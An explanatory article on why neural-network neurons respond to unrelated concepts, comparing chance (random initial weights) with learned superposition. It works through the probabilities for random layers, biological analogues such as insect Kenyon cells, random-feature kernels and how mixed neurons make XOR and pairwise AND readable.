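# Random Features and Polysemantic Neurons: Does Chance Explain Why Neurons Mix Unrelated Concepts?

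## What are polysemantic neurons, and what might cause them?

Polysemantic neurons are units in an artificial neural network that respond to several unrelated properties of the input. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons occur in both image and text networks, and neuroscientists have described similar cells in the brain. Why they arise is an open question. One possible explanation is chance. Training starts from random weights, which mix the inputs to every neuron, and training may leave the mixture in place or build on it. The main rival explanation is that training itself makes concepts share neurons, because there are more concepts worth representing than there are neurons.

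### Layers, neurons, concepts and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, $x$, and puts out another list, $h$. Every entry of $h$ comes from one neuron, which forms a weighted sum of the inputs and then applies an activation function to the sum. For neuron $j$,

$$h_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_j$ is a constant offset and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights determine which inputs make the neuron fire, that is, give a large output. They start at random values, and training then adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors.

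Here, a concept is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in Korean". Most of the literature calls this a "feature", but also uses that word for a neuron's output, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a concept as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. The difficulty matters because a neuron is polysemantic only if its concepts are unrelated, and someone has to judge whether they are.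 Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that there is little doubt in artificial data if the inputs are independent random variables that never interact in the process that generates the data, since a neuron that combines them is then polysemantic. The judgement is less certain for photographs and web pages, where nothing guarantees that the inputs are independent in this way.

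The outputs of a layer with $m$ neurons, its activations, form a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the neurons: three parts of neuron 1 to four parts of neuron 2, say, and nothing of the rest. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight falls on one coordinate. Many researchers work on the assumption that each concept $i$ has a direction $d_i$, and that the activations are roughly a sum over the $n$ concepts,

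$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength with which concept $i$ is present. On a given input only $s$ of these strengths differ from zero. To read off concept $i$, one takes the dot product of $h$ with $d_i$. If the $d_i$ have length one and are all at right angles, the answer is exactly $f_i$. If they overlap, the other active concepts leak into the reading, and researchers call the resulting error interference.

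### Two documented neurons

The cat-and-car neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier often studied in this field. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that the neuron, number 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A hidden common factor, such as a curve that headlights share with eyes, could explain this, so they looked for one with feature visualization, which adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property common to them.

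The example from text is even harder to explain away. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

People usually find polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and noticing that they fall into distinct groups. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) present another InceptionV1 neuron this way in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. It seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles "(and maybe boats)". However, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the top examples for randomly chosen directions show coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this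 result in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a reason to infer little from top examples alone about why neurons mix concepts.

Still, neurons with one simple meaning seem scarce in language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) cites work in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. The remaining neurons aren't necessarily all polysemantic, because some may have no intelligible pattern.

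Polysemantic neurons make interpretability harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could read a connection between two neurons as a relation between two concepts. But if each neuron has five meanings, as Olah and colleagues note, one connection amounts to 25 relations between concepts, which nobody can consider separately.

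Concepts can also be hard to find by looking at individual neurons. When Bricken and colleagues searched their layer's 512 neurons for any with Arabic script among its top 20 examples, they found only one, and just one of its 20 examples was Arabic. But using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set, they found a direction in the same layer whose activity closely tracks Arabic script. This direction draws on at least 27 neurons.

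### When does it make sense to call a neuron mixed?

Some layers, such as word embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words), have no activation function of their own. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights applied to the embedding are multiplied by $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel. The network computes the same thing as before, but every coordinate of the embedding now means something else. So if coordinate 17 mixes two concepts, that is only a result of an arbitrary choice of coordinates, since a different $M$ would have separated them.

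An activation function prevents this. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the numbers before it gives a different result from rotating them after it, and the coordinates are no longer interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its coordinates. (A penalty on each activation during training can also privilege a basis.) A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but does not ensure that they do. Without one, there is no reason to expect each coordinate to represent a single concept, so mixing needs no explanation.

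### Five candidate explanations

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one proposed explanation of it. Chan wrote the 2024 post because researchers and grantmakers kept treating the two as the same thing.

Two of the explanations rely on chance. On the strict random features hypothesis, a neuron's input weights stay close to their random starting values, so the neuron keeps computing the arbitrary mixture it began with. On the incidental polysemanticity hypothesis, the random start happens to give two concepts the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap even though spare neurons exist. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, produced this kind of overlap in a toy model with enough neurons to avoid mixing.

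Learned superposition explains polysemantic neurons by a shortage of neurons relative to concepts. A layer of $m$ neurons has at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, but it can have very many that are nearly orthogonal. If few concepts are active at once, the interference between them stays tolerable, and training can reduce the loss by representing $n > m$ concepts along overlapping directions. Since there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one concept.

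Whether a layer must be in superposition depends on how many concepts it represents, not how many exist in the world. Chan gives the example of a layer of 10,000 neurons in an environment with 10 million concepts. If the layer represents only ten of them, it need not be in superposition, and one might be able to find a linear map that recovers all ten. If it represents a million, no rotation of the axes can give each concept its own axis.

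The case with ten concepts leads to another explanation: the concept directions may be at right angles to one another and yet not line up with the neurons. Take two neurons and two concepts with directions

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1), \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,-1).$$

Concept 1 raises both neurons, while concept 2 raises the first and lowers the second. (If the layer ends in a ReLU, adding a constant to both neurons keeps their values above zero, provided the concept strengths are bounded.) Both neurons look polysemantic because they respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere, since $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to argue that superposition should be defined by the angles between concept directions, which rotation doesn't change, rather than by what neurons respond to.

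Chan suggests that a privileged basis can fail to align the directions with individual neurons because training often ends at a good solution rather than the best one. Sparse concepts, which are absent from most inputs, seldom occur together, so errors that appear only when two of them are present add little to the loss. Noise in the training steps or an explicit penalty on the weights can have a larger effect than these errors.

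Finally, the mixture may be a single useful quantity that people fail to recognise. Chan's illustration is a network that has to multiply two independent numbers, $x$ and $y$. A layer of ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly, but it can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right].$$

A ReLU neuron can compute $x+y$ or $x-y$ as its weighted sum, and a few such neurons together can approximate each square with straight segments. Chan trained a network with four neurons on this task and got this kind of solution across different random starts, data distributions and training settings. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and call them polysemantic. With four neurons for only two quantities, a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the mixing. The neurons combine $x$ and $y$ because their sum and difference are the natural concepts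 for this task.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked whether a neuron that fires for both the financial and the riverside sense of "bank" combines two concepts or just detects the word. They compared sentence pairs using 407 words with several meanings in nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Pairs that used the same word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than pairs that used different words for the same meaning. Correcting for word detection had a modest effect on the total, though. In GPT-2, it removed the label from between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons classed as polysemantic by a standard score, which they consider a conservative lower bound. Word detection also can't explain why a neuron would respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests, which have no word form in common. Chan likewise doubts that unrecognised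 concepts or unnoticed correlations in the data can account for the blatant cases.

Besides these five causes, Bricken and colleagues describe a mixture that lowers the loss without superposition. For example, a network might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and each input might contain exactly one of four equally common concepts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

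Several of these explanations can be true of the same network. Scarcity might force concepts to share neurons while the random starting weights determine which concepts are grouped together, and a few neurons in the same layer might be word detectors that only look mixed. The two chance explanations exclude each other for any one neuron, because its input weights either stayed near their starting values or moved to strengthen an overlap. However, one could hold in an early layer and the other in a late one. Chan guessed in 2024 that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the mixing seen in practice, but acknowledged that nobody had concretely demonstrated the alternatives in real models. Shi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet measured how much rotation, training noise and scarcity each contribute in a trained model.

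### What "random features hypothesis" means

No single paper founded a hypothesis under this name, and the phrase can refer to at least three different claims.

In work on kernel methods, which are machine-learning techniques that compare inputs using a similarity function, a random feature is the output of a neuron whose input weights are set at random and never change. The claim is that with enough random features, training only the output weights can produce a good predictor. This claim doesn't address why neurons in a fully trained network mix unrelated concepts.

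In neuroscience, Jiang and Song (2023) describe in *Random Network* the proposal that randomly sampled connection strengths in brain circuits give neurons nonlinear mixed selectivity. A neuron has mixed selectivity when its response depends on several task variables, and this selectivity is nonlinear when the effects of those variables do not simply add.

In interpretability, the claim is about how polysemantic neurons arise, and it can mean either of the two chance explanations above. From here on, "strict random features hypothesis" means only that neurons mix concepts because their input weights stay close to their random starting values. "Incidental polysemanticity" means only that training has strengthened a chance overlap in a layer with more neurons than it needs. A "random feature", as in kernel methods, is an output with untrained random input weights. "Learned superposition" means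 a trained arrangement with more concepts than dimensions.

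## How does a random projection make one neuron respond to unrelated concepts?

On the strict random features hypothesis, a neuron's mixture of concepts is simply what its starting weights gave it. A short calculation shows how much mixing to expect. Take a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

and let each input coordinate stand for one concept, so that $x_i$ is 1 when concept $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent. The input contains no mixtures, so any mixing has to come from $W$. Each entry of $W$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation one. Every neuron has the same offset, $b_j = -t$. This makes $t$ a threshold, because a neuron fires only if its weighted sum exceeds $t$.

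### Counting concepts per neuron

When concept $i$ is the only one present, the weighted sum at neuron $j$ is just the weight $W_{ji}$. The neuron therefore fires with probability

$$q = P(W_{ji} > t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_t^\infty e^{-z^2/2}\, dz.$$

Let "responds to a concept" mean, for now, that the neuron fires when that concept appears alone. A neuron has $n$ independent weights, and each has the same chance $q$ of exceeding the threshold. The number $K$ of concepts it responds to is then like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin, which follows a binomial distribution:

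$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \text{with mean } nq.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 concepts. At a threshold of two standard deviations, $q$ is about 0.0228, so the average neuron responds to about 23 concepts and practically none responds to fewer than two. At three standard deviations, $q$ is about 0.00135 and the average falls to 1.35. The chance that a neuron responds to two or more is then

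$$1 - (1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1} \approx 1 - 0.259 - 0.350 = 0.391,$$

or about 39%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Threshold $t$ | Mean concepts per neuron | No concept | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 25.9% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| 3.5 | 0.23 | 79.2% | 18.4% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.05% |

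A higher threshold reduces mixing mainly by silencing neurons. No choice of threshold makes most of the layer monosemantic. The share of neurons that respond to exactly one concept peaks at about 37%, when neurons respond to one concept on average ($nq = 1$), and another 37% then respond to nothing. Without a threshold, each neuron responds to about 500 of the 1,000 concepts. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a random layer of this kind.

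These counts include weak responses as well as strong ones. At a threshold of two, a neuron's average output over its roughly 23 concepts is a little under 0.4, but its strongest concept typically produces about 1.2. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most would probably notice a few concepts and miss the rest.

### Why the width of the layer makes no difference

The number of neurons, $m$, doesn't appear in the formula for $K$, because each neuron has its own row of $W$ and adding rows doesn't change the existing ones. At a threshold of three, the expected share of mixed neurons is 39% whether the layer has 100 neurons or 100,000. Only the chance variation around that figure shrinks, from roughly 5 percentage points to 0.15. This makes width useful to vary in an experiment.

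Doubling the number of concepts from 1,000 to 2,000, with the threshold unchanged, raises the share of mixed neurons from 39% to 75%.

Widening the layer gives each concept more neurons. A concept excites $mq$ neurons on average. With a threshold of three, that average is 1.35 in a layer of 1,000 neurons, and about a quarter of the concepts excite none. In a layer of 10,000, the average is 13.5, and very likely every concept excites at least one. A wider random layer therefore covers the concepts better, but its neurons are as mixed as before.

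All this assumes that the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the weights, stays the same as the layer grows. Shrinking the weights in wider layers without changing the offset would reduce the share of mixed neurons.

Drawing the weights again would leave the percentages about the same but change which concepts share a neuron. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, a paper on networks with random weights, opens with a story from AI folklore. Sussman, then a novice, tells Minsky that he has wired a neural net at random so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play tic-tac-toe. Minsky shuts his eyes and says he is doing it so that the room will be empty. The randomly wired net still has preconceptions, though nobody chose them. In the layer above, they are the groupings of concepts produced by one particular draw of $W$.

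### Which concepts end up together

Since the weights are independent, a neuron responds to both concept $i$ and concept $k$ with probability $q^2$, whatever the two concepts are. A neuron that responds to "dog" is as likely to respond to "HTTP request" as to "cat". If there are 1,000 concepts, a neuron that responds to two of them is equally likely to respond to any pair. If each concept were closely related to ten others, only about 1% of these neurons would respond to two closely related concepts. The rest would combine concepts that seem unrelated, like the neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests.

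This holds even if the concepts don't each have their own coordinate, as long as they enter along directions $d_i$ of length one at right angles to each other. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distribution of a vector of independent Gaussian weights, so the sums $w \cdot d_i$ are again independent Gaussians.

Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, plot each neuron as a point whose coordinates measure its selectivity for each variable. If every neuron were selective for only one variable, the points would cluster along the axes. When mixed selectivity is unstructured, the points form a single round cloud, as do the rows of a Gaussian $W$.

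Related concepts get mixed more often if their input directions overlap. The sums $w \cdot d_i$ and $w \cdot d_k$ then have correlation $\rho = d_i \cdot d_k$, so a neuron with a large weight for one concept tends to have a large weight for the other. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, $\rho = 0.5$. At a threshold of two, a neuron that responds to the first concept then has an 18% chance of also responding to the second, compared with 2.3% for concepts at right angles. At a threshold of three, the chances are 6.1% and 0.135%, so the overlap makes sharing about 45 times as likely.

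Even then, a neuron can respond to more unrelated concepts than related ones. Suppose "dog" has ten related concepts at 60 degrees to it and 989 unrelated ones at right angles. At a threshold of three, a neuron that responds to "dog" also responds, on average, to 0.6 related concepts and 1.3 unrelated ones.

This kind of overlap is plausible in the later layers of a trained network, whose inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. Random weights in such a layer would group dogs with cats more often than with web requests. So a neuron's response to related concepts doesn't prove that training grouped them.

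Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, had already worked out how sharing depends on overlap. The perceptron was a hypothetical nervous system for recognising patterns, in which a retina of on-off points feeds a set of "association units". Each unit receives excitatory and inhibitory connections from random points on the retina, and fires if excitation minus inhibition reaches a threshold. Learning changes how strongly a unit influences the responses downstream but doesn't change its random inputs.

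Rosenblatt based the analysis on two probabilities. $P_a$ is the expected share of units that a stimulus activates, which corresponds to $q$ above. $P_c$ is the probability that a unit responding to one stimulus also responds to another. $P_c$ rises to 1 as the two stimuli become identical, and it falls faster than $P_a$ as the threshold goes up.

The chance that a unit responds to two stimuli falls most steeply as their overlap shrinks when the unit fires only if all its inputs are on. Suppose each unit has ten inputs, all excitatory. A unit that responds to the first stimulus must have all ten inputs inside it. If the second stimulus covers 90% of the first, the chance that it also contains all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If it covers half, the chance is about 0.1%. But Rosenblatt found that with lower thresholds, some of the perceptron's units respond to two stimuli that share no illuminated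 points, which makes those units polysemantic.

### Sparse wiring

In the Gaussian layer, every neuron receives input from every concept. Real and artificial networks can also have sparse wiring, in which each neuron receives only a small random selection of the inputs. If a neuron receives input from $k$ of the $n$ concepts with Gaussian weights, the number it responds to is binomial, with a mean of $kq$ and a maximum of $k$. With $k = 10$ and a threshold of one standard deviation, neurons respond to 1.6 concepts on average, and about 49% of them are mixed. A fully connected neuron with the same threshold would respond to about 159 of 1,000 concepts. Sparse wiring and a high threshold both limit mixing, but neither affects whether the remaining concepts are related.

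Insects provide an example of each kind of wiring. Kenyon cells are neurons in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that receives smell signals. In the fruit fly, a Kenyon cell collects these signals through an average of 5.6 claw-like branches, according to *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, and it needs input from several at once to fire. In the locust, each Kenyon cell receives connections from about 400 of 800 input neurons. According to *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, choosing half of the inputs allows the largest number of different combinations, although such broad input seems odd for a cell that responds to few smells. It also makes two randomly chosen cells differ as much as possible, in 400 of their 800 possible inputs on average. As the table above shows, a densely connected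 cell can still be selective if its threshold is high enough.

The fly's wiring is not perfectly random. The review *Drosophila olfaction* reports that inputs carrying food-related smells converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. Biased wiring can therefore make one neuron respond to related concepts even if their input directions don't overlap.

Sparse wiring limits mixing only if each concept occupies few input neurons. Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, modelled inputs in which groups of about 100 neurons become active together. Each group can be treated as a concept. In their cortical settings, each input neuron connects to a given target neuron with probability 0.2. A target then receives an average of 20 connections from each group, and the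 chance of receiving none from a particular group is about two in ten billion. Practically every target therefore receives input from every concept, even though 80% of the possible connections are missing.

Somashekar and Bhalla asked a stricter question, whether inputs from several different groups would land close together on a dendrite, one of the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Nearby inputs can reinforce each other there. They took the total length of a neuron's dendrites to be about 10 millimetres. On a given stretch of 10 micrometres, the expected number of connections from one group is then $20 \times 10/10{,}000 = 0.02$, and the chance of at least one connection from each of three groups is

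$$(1 - e^{-0.02})^3 \approx 8 \times 10^{-6}.$$

A neuron has at least 1,000 such stretches, so this happens somewhere on about 1 neuron in 130, or more if overlapping stretches are counted. Each additional group cuts the chance by a factor of about 50. Somashekar and Bhalla concluded that, in most of the settings they tried, chance alone would probably bring three or four chosen groups together on at least one neuron in a population of 100,000. A larger population makes it more likely that some neuron has a particular combination, but it doesn't change the proportion of neurons that have it.

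Hänni and colleagues used sparse random wiring for a different purpose, to build a layer that detects pairs of concepts. Each neuron is connected to each concept with probability $p$, always with weight 1, and has an offset of $-1$. One active concept brings the sum to zero, so the neuron does not fire until a second brings it to 1. A neuron connected to ten concepts therefore fires for any of their 45 pairs, but a researcher who presented concepts one at a time would conclude that it responds to nothing.

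Width does affect mixing in this construction, because Hänni and colleagues make $p$ depend on it:

$$p = \frac{\log^2 n}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

When the layer becomes four times as wide, each neuron reads half as many concepts. This rule is meant to make it rare for the neurons that read a given pair of concepts to also read a third active concept, which would cause interference. Ordinary random initialisation draws a weight for every connection, so neurons don't read fewer concepts as the layer widens.

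### Several concepts at once

Most real inputs contain more than one concept. If $s$ concepts are present in the Gaussian layer, a neuron adds up $s$ weights, and the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s}$. At a threshold of three, the share of neurons that fire rises from 0.13% for one concept to 6.7% for four and 16% for nine. Many of these neurons fire even though none of the concepts present would be enough alone. For instance, two weights of 1.6 add up to 3.2, which exceeds the threshold. Conversely, a concept with a weight of 3.2 no longer makes the neuron fire if another concept contributes $-0.5$.

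Whether a neuron responds to a concept is now a matter of degree. Averaged over which other concepts are present, a neuron with a weight of 3.5 for "dog" fires on about 57% of inputs that contain a dog and eight other concepts, and on about 16% of inputs that contain nine concepts but no dog. A neuron with a weight of only 1 for "dog" doesn't respond to dogs by the earlier definition, but a dog alongside eight other concepts still raises its firing rate from 16% to 24%. Every nonzero weight changes how often a neuron fires, so every neuron in the layer depends at least slightly on every concept.

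Raising the threshold in proportion to $\sqrt{s}$ would keep firing rare. With nine concepts present, a threshold of nine brings the share of active neurons back to 0.13%. But for one concept to reach this threshold alone, its weight would have to be nine standard deviations above average, which essentially never happens. Such neurons fire only for combinations of concepts, so the binomial table, which assumes one concept at a time, no longer describes them.

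The balance between positive and negative weights also affects how many neurons fire. Suppose each neuron connects to each concept with probability 0.01 and weight 1, and fires if at least two of its concepts are present. About 0.4% of neurons fire when 10 concepts are present, 26% when there are 100, and 80% when there are 300. Gaussian weights are negative as often as positive, so with a threshold above zero, fewer than half the neurons fire however many concepts are present. Rosenblatt noticed similarly that when a perceptron's excitatory and inhibitory connections were about equal, the share of active units varied little with the size of the stimulus.

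Additional concepts also make a given pair harder to detect in a neuron's output. In the Gaussian layer with no threshold, Hänni and colleagues look for a pair by adding the outputs of neurons where the pair's two weights have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of neurons where the signs differ. They have to multiply the result by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{s}$, because the pair's joint effect on a typical neuron shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s}$.

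### From random neurons to kernels

The term "random features" became established in machine learning through work on speeding up kernel machines. These compare each new input with stored training examples using a similarity function, the kernel $k(x, y)$, and this is slow when there are many examples. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* proposed instead passing each input through a layer of random neurons and training only a linear predictor on the outputs.

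Their main construction works for kernels that depend only on the difference $x - y$. It draws $m$ random weight vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ and uses each for two neurons, with outputs $\cos(\omega_j \cdot x)$ and $\sin(\omega_j \cdot x)$. For two inputs, multiplying the matching outputs and adding the products gives

$$\cos(\omega_j \cdot x)\cos(\omega_j \cdot y) + \sin(\omega_j \cdot x)\sin(\omega_j \cdot y) = \cos\big(\omega_j \cdot (x - y)\big).$$

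The average over all the weight vectors approximates the kernel:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(\omega_j \cdot (x-y)\big) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\cos\big(\omega \cdot (x-y)\big)\big] = k(x, y).$$

The distribution of the weights determines the kernel. Independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation one, as in the layer above, give the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$. For other kernels of this kind, Rahimi and Recht draw the weights from the kernel's Fourier transform, which is a probability distribution if the kernel is positive definite and suitably scaled.

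ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights and no threshold have a kernel too, which depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. For inputs of length one, the product of a neuron's two outputs averages 0.5 if the inputs are identical and $1/(2\pi)$, about 0.16, if they are at right angles. The layer as a whole therefore preserves the similarity between inputs, although each neuron's mixture is arbitrary.

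More neurons make this approximation better. For a given pair of inputs, Rahimi and Recht show that the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$, where $m$ is the number of weight vectors. With 1,000 weight vectors, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 1.3%, and with 2,000 it is below 0.01%. The improvement comes entirely from averaging over more neurons, and each neuron is still a random mixture of the whole input.

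## What can a network compute from randomly mixed neurons?

A random layer mixes its inputs in a way that can help the next layer. A linear readout takes one weighted sum of neurons' outputs and compares it with a threshold. Each neuron in the next layer also starts with a weighted sum, so it can directly use only what a linear readout can detect. Random mixing makes it possible for a linear readout to detect some combinations of concepts that it couldn't detect from the original input.

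The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose one neuron outputs $a$, which is 1 when concept A is present and 0 otherwise, and another neuron outputs $b$ for concept B. A readout with weights $u_a$ and $u_b$ and threshold $\theta$ computes XOR only if

$$u_a > \theta, \qquad u_b > \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta, \qquad u_a + u_b \le \theta.$$

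Adding the first two conditions gives $u_a + u_b > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $u_a + u_b > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no choice of weights works, even though the two neurons carry all the information needed.

Adding a third neuron that outputs $a + b$ changes nothing, because the readout could already form that sum. Now let the third neuron have the arbitrary weights 1 and $-0.5$, followed by a ReLU:

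$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.5b).$$

The ReLU neuron $h$, with weights 1 on A and $-0.5$ on B, outputs 1 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 0.5 for both. The readout $4h - 3a + b$ then equals 1 for either concept alone and 0 for both or neither, which is XOR. Any ReLU neuron without an offset would also work if its two weights have opposite signs, as they do in half of all randomly weighted neurons.

### Counting dimensions

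Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, describe this benefit in terms of dimension, which is the smallest number of coordinate axes that can specify a set of activity patterns. Let each column of a matrix $F$ hold the neurons' outputs in one condition, meaning one combination of the variables. The dimension is the rank of $F$, the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. A readout's threshold acts like one more neuron whose output never changes, so it is convenient to include a row of ones. With the conditions in the order neither, A, B, both, the two unmixed neurons give

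$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 3. The neuron that outputs $a+b$ adds the row $(0, 1, 1, 2)$, the sum of the first two rows, and the rank stays at 3. The ReLU neuron adds $(0, 1, 0, 0.5)$, which is not a weighted sum of the others, and the rank rises to 4. There are now as many dimensions as conditions, so a linear readout can give each condition any value at all. Geometrically, four points that lay in a plane have become the corners of a tetrahedron.

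The same argument covers layers of any size. Without an activation function, a layer turns $F$ into $WF$, whose rank can't exceed that of $F$, no matter how many neurons the layer has or how random $W$ is. Any increase in dimension must therefore come from the nonlinearity. Random weights make the neurons respond differently from one another, and Fusi and colleagues list this variety as a separate requirement. A thousand copies of the same nonlinear neuron would together add only one dimension.

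Random mixing helps more when there are more variables or more values per variable. With two yes-or-no variables, there are 16 ways to sort the four conditions into two classes, and unmixed neurons already support 14 of them, all except XOR and its opposite. With five such variables, there are about 4.3 billion ways to sort the 32 conditions, and unmixed neurons support 94,572 of them, or about one in 45,000. Enough random ReLU neurons raise the dimension to 32, which makes every sorting possible. Two variables with ten values each have 100 conditions, but unmixed neurons reach at most 19 dimensions.

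Dimension is harder to measure in real recordings, because any noise moves the points off their plane and gives $F$ the highest possible rank. Researchers can correct for this by counting only the directions in which activity varies more than noise would explain. They can also train readouts on some trials and count the classifications that still work on others, as they have done with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

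### Reading every pair of concepts from one layer

Suppose a layer has to make the AND of every pair of $n$ concepts available to a linear readout. One neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 concepts. Hänni and colleagues proved that a far smaller layer of ReLU neurons with random Gaussian weights and no offsets almost certainly works for all inputs with few active concepts. Each readout must be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct answer, 0 or 1, on every such input. For a fixed number of active concepts, the layer needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ neurons times some power of $\log n$.

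The readout for each pair is the add-or-subtract rule described earlier. For concepts A and B, its weight on neuron $j$ is

$$r_j = \begin{cases} +\eta & \text{if } W_{jA} \text{ and } W_{jB} \text{ have the same sign,} \\ -\eta & \text{if their signs differ.} \end{cases}$$

If B is absent, $W_{jB}$ doesn't affect the neuron's output, but its sign still determines whether the readout adds or subtracts that output. Positive and negative signs are equally likely, so the contributions cancel on average. The same is true if A is absent. If both are present, the two weights reinforce each other in neurons where their signs match and partly cancel in neurons where they differ. The neurons the readout adds are therefore more active, on average, than those it subtracts, and this difference indicates that A and B are both present.

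The size of this difference is easy to calculate when the weights have a standard deviation of one and no other concept is active. With both concepts present, neurons with matching signs output 0.798 on average and the others 0.330. Each group makes up half the layer, so the average contribution per neuron is

$$\frac{0.798 - 0.330}{2} \approx 0.234, \qquad \text{or exactly} \qquad \frac{\sqrt2 - 1}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

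Setting $\eta = 1/(0.234\,m) \approx 4.28/m$ makes the average reading 1. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, for example, the matching half adds up to about 399 and the other half to about 165. The difference of 234, multiplied by 0.00428, is about 1.

Any particular draw of the weights departs somewhat from these averages. With only A present, a neuron contributes its output with a random sign, and this contribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. Over the whole layer, the reading then has a standard deviation of

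$$\frac{4.28}{m} \times 0.71\sqrt m \approx \frac{3.03}{\sqrt m},$$

which is about 0.10 for 1,000 neurons. With both concepts present, the spread per neuron is 0.97 and the reading varies by about 0.13.

This variation comes from the random draw of the weights, so a given layer gets the same pairs wrong every time. With 1,000 neurons and a cut-off halfway between 0 and 1, it misses a few dozen of the 499,500 pairs when both concepts are present. With 4,000 neurons, the noise is half as large, the cut-off lies more than seven standard deviations from the average, and the layer misses practically none. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as neurons are added, while the number of pairs grows only as $n^2$, so the required width depends on the logarithm of $n$.

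Single concepts are readable from the same neurons. Weights of $2.51/m$, with the sign of $W_{jA}$, recover $a$ on average. XOR then follows from

$$a \text{ XOR } b = a + b - 2\,(a \text{ AND } b).$$

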